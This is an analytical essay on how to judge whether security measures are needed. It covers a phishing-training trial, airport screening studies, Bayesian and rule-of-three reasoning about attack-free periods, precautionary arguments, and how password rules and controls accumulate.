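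A deeper problem with comparing firms is that those that adopt a security measure may also differ in other ways. The same review found that among firms hit by ransomware, in which attackers lock up data and demand payment, 69% of those with MFA paid, compared with 81% of those without it. MFA has no obvious effect on a firm's ability to rebuild its systems after an attack. More likely, firms that adopt MFA are better run in general and keep better backups. If so, better management probably also explains some of their advantage on other security outcomes.

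The bias can also make a measure look worse than it is. Banks spend heavily on security but still suffer many attacks because they hold a lot of money, so someone who naively compared them with other firms would conclude that their security measures attract thieves. The few products whose users did worse are therefore hard to judge. One insurer found that firms with internet-facing devices from Fortinet, which sells software for connecting to an office network from outside, were three times as likely to make a claim. The software may be at fault, or the firms that buy it may differ from other firms in some way.

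Company size also complicates these tests. Researchers studying web hosting companies found that the number of addresses and domains each company managed explained 71% of the variation in how much criminals abused its network. Adding dozens of security indicators explained another 3%.

Woods and Seymour put reducing the number of ways into a system first and installing updates quickly second. None of the 18 studies was a randomised trial, eleven came from industry, and both Woods and Seymour worked for Coalition, an insurer whose data they used. They pointed out that the top measures are mostly ones nobody can sell, which is somewhat reassuring. They also warned that researchers study what they can see from outside a firm, so the ranking may leave out measures that are hard to observe.

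### Randomised trials of phishing training

If researchers assign a security measure at random, the results aren't skewed by careful people choosing it more often. Phishing is convenient to test this way because an employer can create the condition stated in the claim at any time by sending its staff fake phishing emails, then count who clicks.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analyses a trial of this kind at UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system. Its security staff randomly divided 19,789 employees into five groups. In 2023 the hospital system sent each employee one fake phishing email a month for eight months, using ten designs in total. In four of the groups, people who clicked on the link landed on a training page, which was either text or an interactive exercise, and either general or about the email they had clicked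 on. People in the control group who clicked saw an ordinary error message. Each group had about 3,950 people, more than the 2,693 that Ho and colleagues calculated they needed for a 90% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points, after allowing for several comparisons.

Training helped only slightly. Trained employees clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained ones. After adjusting for the type of email and other factors, their odds of clicking were 9.5% lower, with a margin of error from 5% to 14%. The choice of email mattered far more. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, while 31% clicked on one about a change to the vacation policy. Over the eight months, 56% of employees clicked at least once.

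The trial showed that training reduces clicks, but by less than five percentage points. Ho and colleagues concluded that training in its usual form is unlikely to be worth the time and money. This seems reasonable, although they studied a single organisation and measured clicks on harmless emails rather than stolen passwords. All the employees, including the control group, also had to take a general security course every year, so the trial measured only what the training pages added to that course.

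They also found that employees who had taken the yearly course recently were no less likely to click than those who had taken it long ago. The course could still have had a small but permanent effect, in which case the date wouldn't matter. Ho and colleagues assumed that any benefit would fade, because in earlier studies people's scores on security quizzes fell back after a few months. They couldn't check this because they had no group that had never taken the course.

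One reason for the small effect is that few employees read the training. Over half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Those who finished an interactive exercise later had 19% lower odds of clicking than those who opened one without finishing. But the researchers didn't randomly assign who would finish, so this may only show that conscientious people do their training and also read their email carefully. Ho and colleagues doubted this explanation because people who finished the reading page did no better afterwards. That doesn't rule it out, though. Employees could finish the reading page by pressing a button at the bottom, whereas the exercise required an answer to every question, so those who finished the exercise may have been more conscientious.

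Earlier trials had conflicting results. Ho and colleagues described one by Lain and colleagues, who followed 14,000 employees of another organisation for 15 months and found that people who received training clicked more often than people who didn't. Caputo and colleagues found no significant difference. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), a paper on simulated phishing campaigns, lists a 2017 experiment in which Jensen and colleagues taught one group mindfulness techniques and another group rules for spotting phishing. The mindfulness group resisted phishing better than both the rules group and people with no training. The claim that phishing training works is probably too vague to test, because it covers both a page that people close after ten seconds and a lesson that they actually take.

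The control group in San Diego was important. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) describes a study in which staff received more than 13,000 fake emails. The first round went out before any mandatory training to provide a baseline, and staff were randomly divided into 30 groups to make it harder for colleagues to warn one another. A baseline is useful only if later emails are about as tempting as the first. An organisation that began with the vacation policy email and ended with the Outlook password email would see clicks fall from 31% to 2% without training anybody.

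In 2016, Herley asked whether examining emails for suspicious links was a better use of effort than turning on two-factor authentication. He gave this as an example of a question that people could answer only by comparing assumptions. There is now some evidence. Extra login checks seem to prevent more than nine in ten break-ins at the accounts that have them, while training prevented about one click in ten at best. Marsh's insurance figures rank training (1.76) above multi-factor authentication (1.44), but Marsh did not adjust for other differences between firms. On balance, extra login checks look like the better use of effort, though nobody seems to have compared the two in a single trial.

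### Metal detectors and the attacks that replaced hijackings

Trials like the one in San Diego can't show whether attackers who fail in one place go somewhere else. Researchers have studied this question for airports. Lum, Kennedy and Sherley (2006), in *The Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies*, searched for evaluations of measures against terrorism. Among more than 20,000 publications, they found 354 that even suggested an evaluation, and seven that were in their field and used an at least moderately rigorous method.

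Several of the seven studies examined the metal detectors and passenger screening that airports introduced in the early 1970s. They compared the number of attacks per period, usually a quarter of a year, before and after the change. Lum and colleagues combined the results and found that hijackings fell by about 6.3 per period (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 8.8), while other attacks, such as bombings, assassinations and hostage-taking, rose by about 6.8 (3.7 to 9.8). Across all the findings, the net effect was a fall of about one attack, which could easily have been due to chance.

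There is good evidence that metal detectors reduce hijackings, but none that they reduce terrorism. An airport manager may care mostly about hijackings, while a government presumably cares about terrorism. People who state a condition in advance should therefore also say whose losses they will count. If the bank's rule merely sends thieves to the bank next door, its manager may be satisfied, but a regulator responsible for both banks has gained nothing.

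The figures are uncertain. Lum and colleagues combined studies that covered overlapping years, often shared data and some authors, and counted attacks by the month, quarter or year. They warned readers to treat the combined numbers as illustrations only. A before-and-after comparison also can't separate the effect of metal detectors from that of anything else that changed at the time. Bombings may have risen because would-be hijackers switched to bombs, as some of the original researchers thought, or bombings may have been increasing anyway. Counting attacks also gives a hijacking that everyone survives the same weight as a bombing that kills dozens.

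In the combined studies, attacks changed by −0.45 per period, with an interval from −2.17 to 1.27, after governments fortified embassies and gave diplomats more protection. Lum and colleagues said that these measures did not appear effective. This is the kind of result Herley worried about, because a defender of the measures could reply that attacks on embassies are rare and that attackers adapt, and nobody had named a condition beforehand that would settle the matter.

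There is more research now. In *Criminal justice interventions for preventing radicalisation, violent extremism and terrorism*, Sydes, Hine and colleagues (2023) searched 63,763 records for studies of what police, courts and prisons do about terrorism, and kept 70, including 16 randomised trials. Only 14 of the 70 counted terrorist incidents, and only one looked at whether a measure had moved attacks elsewhere or had spread its benefits. Many of the others measured how well investigators detect suspicious activity or how well agencies work together. These are easier to measure than attacks, and improving them may well help, but a police force can share information efficiently without preventing attacks.

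### Which measures people can test

Outcome studies work best for attacks that hit many people often and that the victims notice, such as account takeovers, phishing and card fraud. A company with hundreds of millions of users can switch a measure on for a random half of them and may have the 47 victims it needs within days. A small bank can't do this alone, but it could pool its results with other banks, much as hospitals pool patients in trials of treatments for rare diseases. The testers must also be able to give the measure to some people and withhold it from others, which rules out testing a new law or a change to equipment that everyone shares.

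Measures that matter only in an emergency are harder to test, but people can sometimes stage the emergency. A shipping line can order passengers into the lifeboats in harbour, and a bank can hire an expert to attack its own password file and see how many passwords he recovers in a week. These tests can expose a measure that doesn't work, but they don't show how often the emergency will arise, and a staged attack is only as inventive as the people who plan it.

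Measures against rare, severe and carefully planned attacks, such as hijackings or the theft of a military secret, are the hardest to test. Showing that a measure halves the number of such attacks would take decades of records, and the attackers, the targets and the measure itself would all change in that time. For a catastrophe that has never happened, there are no records. People can still test parts of a measure. An airport can send its own staff through the metal detector with hidden knives and count how many it detects, but this doesn't count the hijackers whom the detector deterred, and deterrence may be most of the benefit.

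## What a period without attacks does show

Even where nobody can run a trial, people usually know how long they have gone without an attack. Herley proved that a quiet period can't refute the claim that a measure is necessary, but evidence can count against a claim without refuting it. A clear chest X-ray doesn't prove that a patient has no pneumonia, yet the doctor is right to think pneumonia less likely than before. This is probably the best reply to Herley, and Bayes' rule, named after an eighteenth-century English clergyman, puts a number on it:

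odds afterwards = odds beforehand × P(quiet | needed) / P(quiet | not needed)

P(quiet | needed) is the probability of a quiet period if the measure is needed. The fraction compares how well the two hypotheses predict what happened. If both predict it equally well, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change.

The philosopher Elliott Sober used this comparison to analyse the saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. A geologist who searches a plain and finds no seashells has a good argument that the sea never covered it, because a sea would probably have left shells. If she hasn't looked, she has no argument, since she would have found nothing whether or not the sea had covered the plain. How much a quiet period shows therefore depends on how likely an attack was to occur and be noticed.

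### Quiet years without the measure

The bank's old accounts never had the 15-character rule. Suppose the manager starts at even odds on whether they need it. She assumes that a thief has a 10% chance each year of guessing one of their passwords if they need the rule, and no chance if they don't. Five years without a guessed password then have a probability of 0.9⁵, or 0.59, if the rule is needed, and of 1 if it isn't. The odds that the rule is needed fall from 1:1 to 0.59:1, which is a drop in probability from 50% to about 37%.

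The result depends heavily on the assumed yearly chance of 10%. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, five years without an attack lower the 50% only to 49.9%.

| Yearly chance of a break-in, if the rule is needed | Probability that it is needed after 5 quiet years | After 20 | After 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 37% | 11% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 49% | 45% | 38% |
| 0.1% | 49.9% | 49.5% | 48.7% |

The manager would have to wait 28 years to get from 50% to 5% if the yearly chance is 10%, and more than 2,900 years if it is 0.1%. As Herley's proof requires, the probability never reaches zero, but someone deciding about passwords can treat 0.5% much like zero.

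The starting odds are a matter of judgement. A head of security who begins 90% sure that the rule is needed is still 84% sure after five years without an attack, at the 10% rate. He and the manager will still disagree, but both should multiply their odds by 0.59.

A bigger difficulty is that the head of security never mentioned 10%. He said "some day", and until he names a rate, nobody can work out the probability of five years without an attack, which Bayes' rule requires.

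The manager may also not know which rate to assume. She could split her 50% probability that the rule is needed equally between the 10% rate and the 0.1% rate. After 20 quiet years, that probability falls to 36%, with almost nine-tenths of it on the 0.1% rate. After 50 years it is still 32%. Quiet years are strong evidence against versions of the claim in which attacks are frequent, but weak evidence against versions in which they are rare.

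When the head of security switches from saying attacks are frequent to saying they are rare after a quiet decade, he may be following the evidence. But he should admit that the rule is worth much less than he used to say, because if the chance of an attack is 0.1% a year, the rule prevents a hundredth as many break-ins as it would at 10%.

### Quiet years with the measure in place

For the accounts that do have long passwords, however, a year without thefts has a probability of 1 whether the rule stops every thief or there are no thieves. Five such years therefore don't change the odds between these two explanations, and a hundred wouldn't either.

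Quiet years do count against a third possibility, that thieves are trying and the rule is useless. If the manager gives each of the three a probability of one in three, and a useless rule would let a thief in with a 10% chance each year, then five quiet years leave her with:

| | Before | After 5 quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| Thieves are trying and the rule stops them | 33% | 39% |
| There is no threat | 33% | 39% |
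| Thieves are trying and the rule is useless | 33% | 23% |

The record supports both the head of security's rule and the manager's suspicion that nobody is trying, so each can correctly cite it. Something like this probably kept the quarrel over masked passwords going, since the same lack of thefts supported both sides.

Sober discussed a similar problem using the astronomer Arthur Eddington's story about a fishing net. If the holes in the net are ten inches wide, the catch will contain no small fish, whether or not there are any in the lake. To learn about small fish, someone has to use a net with smaller holes. The bank can do the equivalent by looking at its old accounts. Similarly, people who study AI can look at models that anyone may download and strip of their safeguards.

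The manager can also look at evidence other than break-ins, such as the log of failed guesses. Suppose systematic guessing would appear in the log in 90% of years if thieves were trying, and in 5% of years if they weren't, because of false alarms. A year with a clean log then multiplies the odds that thieves are trying by 0.10/0.95, which lowers a 50% probability to about 10%. The manager learns far more from this than from five years without a break-in.

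This test is unreliable when a measure deters attackers. Thieves may read the password rule on the bank's sign-up page and go elsewhere, so the log is clean because the rule works. A clean log is therefore better evidence when attackers don't know about the measure. A visible alarm box may keep burglars away, but a hidden alarm can't, so if the hidden alarm never goes off, there were probably few burglars. Where deterrence is possible, the manager can check whether similar banks without the rule have more trouble with password guessing. If they don't, deterrence is a less plausible explanation for the clean log.

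Some successful attacks go unnoticed, which also weakens the evidence from the old accounts. If the bank notices only three break-ins in ten, a 10% yearly chance of a break-in becomes a 3% chance of a recorded one. Five years without a recorded break-in then lower the manager's 50% to 46%, rather than to the 37% that would apply if the bank noticed every break-in. If it notices none, the quiet years are no evidence. Herley opened his paper by recalling that leaks by the intelligence contractor Edward Snowden and a stream of breaches at large institutions had exposed major flaws in things people had used for years without incident. A quiet decade is much better evidence about fraud than about espionage, because a spy who copies a file leaves the original in place.

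### How much risk ten quiet years leave open

The manager may prefer to ask how large the yearly risk could still be, given the record. Statisticians have a rule of thumb for this that needs no starting odds. If the risk is p each year, and the years are independent, the chance of n quiet years is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the upper end of the usual 95% confidence interval:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

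The approximation, known as the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3 and that of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it, for n above 30, to surgeons reporting series of operations without a death or a complication. For ten years without an attack, it gives 30%, while the exact figure is about 26%.

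A bank that has gone ten years without a break-in therefore can't exclude, by this standard, a risk of one in four every year. To push the limit below 1 in 1,000, it would need about 3,000 quiet years. (The 95% means that if the risk were really 26%, ten quiet years in a row would happen only one time in twenty. It doesn't mean that the risk is below 26% with 95% probability.)

The limit falls much faster if the bank can count accounts as well as years. With 3,000 old accounts and no break-ins in a year, the limit is 3/3,000, or 0.1% per account. Counting this way is fair if thieves attack accounts one at a time. But if the danger is that someone steals the whole file of hashed passwords, all 3,000 accounts are exposed together, and a year without a break-in counts as a single trial.

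The rule of three can give implausibly high limits because it ignores earlier evidence. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new contrast agent, a substance that makes organs show up on scans. The old agent caused a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients. Doctors tried the new one on 167 patients and saw no reactions, so the rule gives a limit of 1.8%, twelve times the known risk of the old agent. Winkler and colleagues used the old agent's record to assume an average risk of 0.15% and a 95% chance that the new agent's risk was below 0.75%. After adding the results from the 167 patients, they estimated the risk at 0.022%, with a 95% limit of 0.11%.

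Most of the gap between 1.8% and 0.11% comes from what they assumed before seeing any patients. Starting from a neutral assumption doesn't solve this, because statisticians use several, and these disagree when there are few trials. For ten trials without an event, Winkler and colleagues found that the limit ranged from almost zero to 24%, depending on which neutral assumption was used. Two people who argue about what ten quiet years prove are mostly arguing about what they believed beforehand. They would do better to look at the record of similar banks, which is the bank's equivalent of the old contrast agent.

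Taking the highest figure for the rate of false alarms can lead people to underestimate a danger. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder in a screening programme that had given about 13,000 correct negative results. The probability that she had the disorder was about 2% using the rule of three for the rate of false alarms, and about 5% using the best estimate of that rate. A bank that overestimates how often its intrusion alarm goes off for nothing will likewise underestimate the probability of an intrusion when the alarm is real.

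*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the rule's high estimates compound when people combine several risks. Suppose there are ten independent kinds of attack, and the bank has suffered none of them in ten years. If it assigns each kind the limit of 26%, it will calculate a 95% chance of at least one attack next year. But if it applies the rule once to all ten kinds together, the limit on that chance is only 26%.

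All these figures assume that next year will resemble the last ten. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein recounts that the economist John Maynard Keynes listed this among the assumptions people fall back on when they can't calculate the future. Keynes thought it "liable to collapse". The assumption is especially doubtful for attacks, because attackers can change their methods. If thieves get a much faster way to guess passwords, the earlier years without attacks lose most of their value as evidence.

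### Acting on a claim that nobody can refute

People buy smoke alarms without expecting a fire, and a bank might keep its password rule in the same spirit. The argument from stakes runs as follows:

1. Nobody can rule out that a disastrous attack will come if the measure is absent.
2. The attack would cause an enormous loss, and the measure would prevent it.
3. The measure costs less than that loss multiplied by the probability of the attack.
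4. People should take a precaution that costs less than the loss it can be expected to prevent.
5. Therefore they should adopt the measure.

A security measure can be worth its cost even if an attack is unlikely, so the argument for it doesn't require anyone to believe that it is necessary. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, wrote that a 1 in 100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths deserves extremely serious attention, and he thought that heavy spending against terrorism could be reasonable even if attacks were unlikely.

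Most of the difficulty is in getting from premise 1 to premise 3. Herley's result supports premise 1, but premise 1 is only that the probability is above zero, while premise 3 is that it is large enough to justify the cost. Suppose the 15-character rule costs the bank $200,000 a year in help-desk calls and would prevent a theft of $50 million. The rule pays for itself if the yearly chance of such a theft is above 0.4%. Ten years without a theft are compatible with a chance of 0.4%, or one far higher or lower, so they are not evidence for or against the rule.

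The bank should also count the cost of its customers' time. If the rule adds five seconds to each login, and 200,000 customers each log in 100 times a year, they spend about 28,000 extra hours logging in. At $20 an hour, this costs them about $560,000. Including this cost raises the break-even probability from 0.4% to about 1.5%.

Sunstein recommends this kind of break-even analysis when people can't assign probabilities. In his example, a cybersecurity regulation costs $100 million and brings benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion. It is worth having whatever the probabilities are, because even the smallest benefit exceeds the cost. Few security measures meet that condition. The benefit is usually zero if no attack comes, so someone still has to estimate how likely an attack is.

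Others would change premise 4. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) distinguishes two reasons for giving bad scenarios extra weight. One is that their probabilities are unknown. The other, which the paper defends as better, is that people may care more about bad scenarios even when they know the exact probabilities. If so, a bank can reasonably pay more than the expected loss, as homeowners do for fire insurance. But the same is true of any serious risk, and the bank has no additional reason to pay more just because nobody can refute the head of security.

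If nobody can estimate the probability at all, one option is to follow the maximin rule and choose the course whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner would apply it when people have no reliable probabilities, care little about what the precaution makes them give up, and would otherwise risk something unacceptable. Sunstein replied that this argument is nearly trivial if the precaution costs $1, and that real precautions usually cost much more. But he ended near Gardiner's position. He considered strong measures reasonable against a genuine catastrophe of unknown probability when waiting to learn more would be imprudent, and if people take too many, "well, so be it". He had already defended such precautions in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), partly because politicians put off measures that cost money now and bring benefits much later.

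According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, regulators waited for proof that asbestos caused lung disease, and by the time they had it, it was often too late to prevent severe damage. This is a good reason not to demand proof before acting, but a weaker reason to act on claims that nobody could ever test, because people could find evidence of asbestos's harm by examining workers.

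### Whether the same argument justifies every measure

Premise 1 is true of any measure, even a rule that customers must choose their passwords on a Tuesday. If the imagined loss is large enough, even a tiny probability seems to justify the cost, so anyone who wants a measure adopted only has to imagine a larger loss.

The argument can recommend opposite measures. Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, describe the philosopher Neil Manson's objection to what he called the catastrophe principle, which requires precautions whenever a catastrophe is merely possible. He compared it to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because unbelief might bring eternal suffering. But for all anyone knows, God punishes people who believe for that reason, and a precaution might likewise lead to catastrophe. Long passwords, for example,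 might drive customers to store them all with one company, which a thief then robs. Sunstein made a similar complaint about the strong form of the precautionary principle, which calls for regulation whenever there is a possible risk, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He argued that because regulating and doing nothing both carry risks, the principle forbids both and "leads in no direction at all". In *The Precautionary Principle as a Basis for Decision Making* (2005), he listed homeland security and war among the areas where people might apply it.

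Nobody can afford every measure, as Herley himself pointed out, so people have to leave some out, but a limited budget doesn't determine which ones. Sunstein imagined a society that faces up to a thousand potentially catastrophic hazards of unknown probability and as many lesser hazards of known probability. If it pays to eliminate even one of the catastrophic hazards, it may have no money left for a lesser but still extremely bad one that has a 90% chance of happening.

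Comparing costs helps with that only partly, because it can favor a silly rule. If a rule about Tuesdays cost the bank $20,000 a year, it would need only a 0.04% chance of preventing the $50 million theft to justify its cost. That is a tenth of the chance the 15-character rule needs, even before counting the customers' time.

The Tuesday rule lacks any account of how it would stop a thief. Gardiner wanted people to consider only "realistic" threats, and even the strong principle that Sunstein attacked required some scientific plausibility. The head of security can explain how long passwords would prevent a theft in which someone copies the file of hashes, recovers the short passwords, and moves money before the bank stops him. The bank can investigate each step separately. If it puts the yearly chance of a stolen file at 2%, and each of the other two steps at one in two, the chance of the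 whole theft is 0.5% a year. That is above the 0.4% at which the password rule pays for itself, but below the 1.5% that applies if the bank counts its customers' time. The dispute is now only about whether the bank should count that time and whether the 2% is right.

Asking for a mechanism won't exclude everything that it should. Experts are good at inventing attacks, and even an attack that only counts the asterisks in a password prompt has a mechanism. It is also hard to say how much evidence a threat needs before it counts. Turner and Hartzell pointed out that if the standard is too low, every activity counts as a threat, and if it is too high, the precautionary principle no longer applies to the uncertain cases people wanted it for. Sunstein added that dismissing a threat as unrealistic already means giving it a low probability, so Gardiner's test works only if people know at least something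 about the odds.

It may be better to match the response to the strength of the evidence than to look for a single threshold. Sunstein suggested that weak evidence of harm should lead to research, somewhat stronger evidence to public disclosure, and still stronger evidence to regulation. If the head of security can describe an attack but has never seen one, the bank could start by recording failed password guesses and finding out how often other banks lose their password files. If such losses are common, the bank could warn customers with short passwords, and make them change those passwords if thieves begin to use the stolen files.

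## How measures and spending accumulate, and what has removed them

A bank that takes only small, well-argued steps can still end up with many rules. Suppose the head of security sets the 15-character minimum after another bank loses its password file. He forbids reuse a year later, when a thief robs a customer who had reused their bank password at a careless online shop. He forbids writing passwords down after a burglar finds a customer's password in a desk drawer. He adds another rule after a conference speaker describes an attack that nobody has carried out yet. He has a reason for adding each rule, and nothing that happens afterwards gives him grounds to drop any of them.

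Herley called this process a ratchet. A successful attack, or a plausible description of one, suggests that the existing measures aren't sufficient, which is an argument for adding another. An argument for removing a measure would require observing that it wasn't necessary, which his proof rules out. Herley also complained in his slides that the advice to "think like an attacker" makes people look for missing measures, while the field has no culture of checking whether it needs the ones it has.

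He thought waste was inevitable unless people never accepted a measure by mistake. Even that might not be enough, because a measure can be useful when the bank adopts it and pointless 20 years later. If the bank adds five measures a year and removes none, it has 100 after 20 years and 200 after 40. But if each measure has a 5% chance of removal every year, the total levels off at 5/0.05, or 100. With a 1% chance, it levels off at 500. Even rare removal therefore keeps the total from growing forever, though the limit may be too high for the bank to notice the difference.

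Herley pointed out that if engineers verify a piece of software unnecessarily, they mostly waste that effort once. An unnecessary password rule, however, requires some effort from every customer for as long as it lasts.

### A hundred passwords

Rules that are sensible one at a time can be impossible to follow together. Florêncio, Herley and van Oorschot, in *Password Portfolios and the Finite-Effort User* (2014), considered someone who has 100 accounts and obeys two common rules: choose strong random passwords, and never use one twice. Suppose each password has 40 bits, meaning that the user picks it at random from 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, possibilities. A hundred of them come to 4,000 bits. The user must also remember which password belongs to which account, and there are 100 × 99 × 98 × … × 1 ways to match them, a number written 100!. The total is:

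100 × 40 + log₂(100!) ≈ 4,000 + 525 = 4,525 bits

That is about as much as the order of 20 shuffled packs of cards. (The 525 bits are arguably double counting, since someone who has learned the passwords in the order of the accounts already knows which goes where. But few people could memorise 4,000 random bits either.)

Herley blamed the absurd result on treating sufficient measures, such as avoiding reuse, as necessary ones. The difference matters when rules pile up. If Y is the set of secure arrangements and each rule Xᵢ really is necessary, then every Xᵢ contains the whole of Y, and so does their overlap:

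Y ⊆ X₁ ∩ X₂ ∩ X₃ ∩ …

If anything is secure, measures that are all necessary can therefore be met together, but measures that are only sufficient may be impossible to combine. Herley warned that people overlook this danger because they assume that whatever is necessary must also be possible.

His warning gives the bank's manager a new argument. If no customer can follow all the rules, and at least some customers are secure, then at least one rule is unnecessary, though she still can't tell which. The head of security could reject this argument by insisting that no customer is secure, but he would then have trouble explaining what the rules achieve.

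Florêncio and his co-authors gave up the rules instead. They counted the user's effort as well as the losses from theft, and concluded that a strategy with no weak passwords and no reuse is worse than one that allows some of both, because effort spent on a forgotten forum account leaves less for the bank account. A password manager, which remembers the passwords for the user, makes the two rules compatible again, but it keeps all the passwords in one place.

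### Experts asked for the most important advice

People who can't take every security measure need to know which to take first. Herley doubted that experts could tell them, and cited a survey by three Google researchers, *no one can hack my mind* (Ion, Reeder and Consolvo, 2015). In early 2014, they asked 231 people with at least five years in computer security to name the three most important things they did to protect themselves online. Only 35% gave the most common answer, installing software updates, while 25% mentioned unique passwords, 20% two-factor authentication, 19% strong passwords and 12% a password manager.

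These figures exaggerate the disagreement, because anyone with three answers has to leave out things they believe in. When Ion and colleagues showed the experts a list of 20 pieces of advice, far more of them agreed. For example, 65% called installing operating-system updates very good advice. But the ratings make a doubtful ranking. Being suspicious of links got the top mark from 60% of the experts, and two-factor authentication from 47%. The studies of phishing training and login checks published since then suggest the opposite order. (The experts also had to consider whether ordinary users would follow the advice, and a second login check may have seemed a lot to ask in 2014.)

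A later study, *A Comprehensive Quality Evaluation of Security and Privacy Advice on the Web* (Redmiles, Warford and colleagues, 2020), found the same reluctance to leave anything out. The researchers collected 374 different recommendations from 1,264 documents and had 41 professionals assess them. The professionals considered 89% of the recommendations effective, and between them placed 118 in the "top 5".

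The way people write security advice helps to explain why it accumulates. For *Who Comes Up with this Stuff?* (2023), Neil, Sri Ramulu and colleagues interviewed 21 people who write such advice for the general public, most of them freelancers or university staff. These writers tried to cover as much as possible and drew on many outside sources. They typically revisited a text only after a major security event, and made few if any deliberate attempts to cut or demote the less important parts. This is close to a direct observation of advice being added but rarely removed, although the sample is small and nobody is obliged to follow the advice. Neil and colleagues recommended reviewing advice on a fixed schedule, so that writers would sometimes reread it when no major event had prompted them to.

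### Dekker's ageing defences

The fullest recent account of the ratchet in large organisations is *Uncertainty in Security* (Dekker, 2025), the inaugural lecture of Martijn Dekker, chief information security officer of the Dutch bank ABN AMRO and a part-time professor at the University of Amsterdam. Dekker argued that defences age as they fill up with controls (his word for measures) whose effect nobody knows, a process he called "cyber senescence". Drawing on Herley's proof, he said that controls are easy to add and hard to remove. He compared the result to an octopus, which evolved to grow quickly but whose body falls apart after three or four years because harmful genes that act late in life have accumulated.

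Dekker illustrated the growth with the Cybersecurity Framework, a widely used guide from NIST. He said it had 400 controls in its first version and about 1,200 in version 2.0. NIST's documents don't support these figures. NIST (2024) describes the framework as a set of outcomes, "not a checklist of actions to perform", and refers readers elsewhere for controls. At the most detailed level, the previous version listed 108 outcomes and version 2.0 lists 106.

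He may have been thinking of a different NIST publication, SP 800-53, which is a catalogue of controls. FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for government use, counts 1,014 active controls and enhancements in the 2026 edition of its *Full Rev5 Control Reference*. *How many controls are in NIST 800-53?*, a page by the compliance firm ComplianceForge, gives 1,189, including deprecated ones. Either number could be the source of his "about 1,200". It is unclear where the 400 came from, so it is best not to rely on his claim that the number tripled.

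The framework gives his argument some support, though its size does not. NIST published a table showing what happened to every item it withdrew between the two versions. It had moved each one elsewhere or merged it into others, so the total fell by two without NIST deciding that organisations could stop doing anything. This doesn't prove that any item was useless, and the outcomes are so broad ("Incidents are contained") that it is hard to imagine an argument for dropping them.

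Dekker also presents evidence that defences can do damage. In 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million computers and disrupted hotels, hospitals and ports. This is a good reason not to assume that an extra control is harmless. But CrowdStrike's customers had bought the product fairly recently and wanted what it did, so this isn't a case of accumulated waste.

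He called for organisations to prune their controls, but how to recognise waste is still an open question on his research agenda. He also thinks risk calculations are too rough for most security decisions. That makes pruning harder, because someone who wants to remove a control needs at least a rough idea of what it contributes.

### Who gains from another measure

Dekker blamed commercial incentives as well as logic. He described security as a source of revenue for the computer industry. Software companies sell products with flaws because testing takes time and money, and other companies then sell protection against those flaws. He considered the security industry useful, even essential, but its income depends on software staying weak and customers staying unsure how weak it is. Sellers therefore have little reason to tell customers which products to cancel.

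The buyer also has reasons to keep security measures. New European laws on digital security make executives personally liable for serious failings, and Dekker expects them to be "rather safe than sorry". The bank's head of security will be blamed if he drops a rule and a theft follows, but if he keeps a useless one, customers lose a few seconds at a time, which never appears in his budget. The total loss can be large. Ion and colleagues repeated an estimate that one hour from every internet user in the United States is worth $2.5 billion.

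In March 2013, the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) announced that airline passengers could soon carry small pocket knives again. The agency reasoned that locked and reinforced cockpit doors had made such knives much less useful to a hijacker, and that searching for them distracted its staff from looking for bombs. Flight attendants, airlines and members of Congress objected, and the TSA dropped the plan in June. The agency may well have been right, but the objectors did not need to refute its argument because they only had to picture a stabbing on a plane.

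These incentives would keep useless measures in place even if every claim about them were testable, so a rule's survival is not necessarily evidence for Herley's argument. Some rules survive because nobody can show that they are unnecessary, and others because the people who could remove them would gain nothing by doing so.

### How many attacks a budget must prevent

The bank worked out earlier how likely a theft would have to be for its password rule to pay for itself. The political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart applied the same method to the whole of US homeland security in *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011). Let C be the yearly cost of the measures, L the loss from one successful attack, and R the share of the risk that the measures remove. The measures break even if the number of attacks that would otherwise succeed each year is:

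N = C / (L × R)

By their estimate, the United States was spending about $75 billion a year more on homeland security than before the attacks of 11 September 2001. They assumed, generously in their view, that the extra money removed 45% of the risk, on top of what older measures already did. They put the damage from an attack like the attempted car bombing in Times Square in 2010 at $100 million. The extra spending then pays for itself only if there would otherwise be 1,667 such attacks a year, or more than four a day. (The extra money would avert 750 of these, which at $100 million each comes to $75 billion.)

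Everything depends on the size of the attack, as the same formula shows for larger losses and for a less effective budget.

| Loss from one attack | Attacks needed per year if the spending removes 45% of the risk | If it removes 10% |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 1,667 | 7,500 |
| $5 billion | 33 | 150 |
| $200 billion | 0.83 | 3.8 |
| $5 trillion | 0.03 | 0.15 |

The September 11 attacks cost roughly $200 billion on a broad count. The spending would be worthwhile if the threat were an attack of that size every 14 months, or one costing $5 trillion, such as a nuclear explosion in a large city, every 30 years. A defender of the budget can therefore accept the method and reply that the car bomb is the wrong example. Mueller answers that terrorists are extremely unlikely to get a nuclear weapon. A budget spent largely on things like airport screening also seems unlikely to remove 45% of the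 risk of a nuclear attack.

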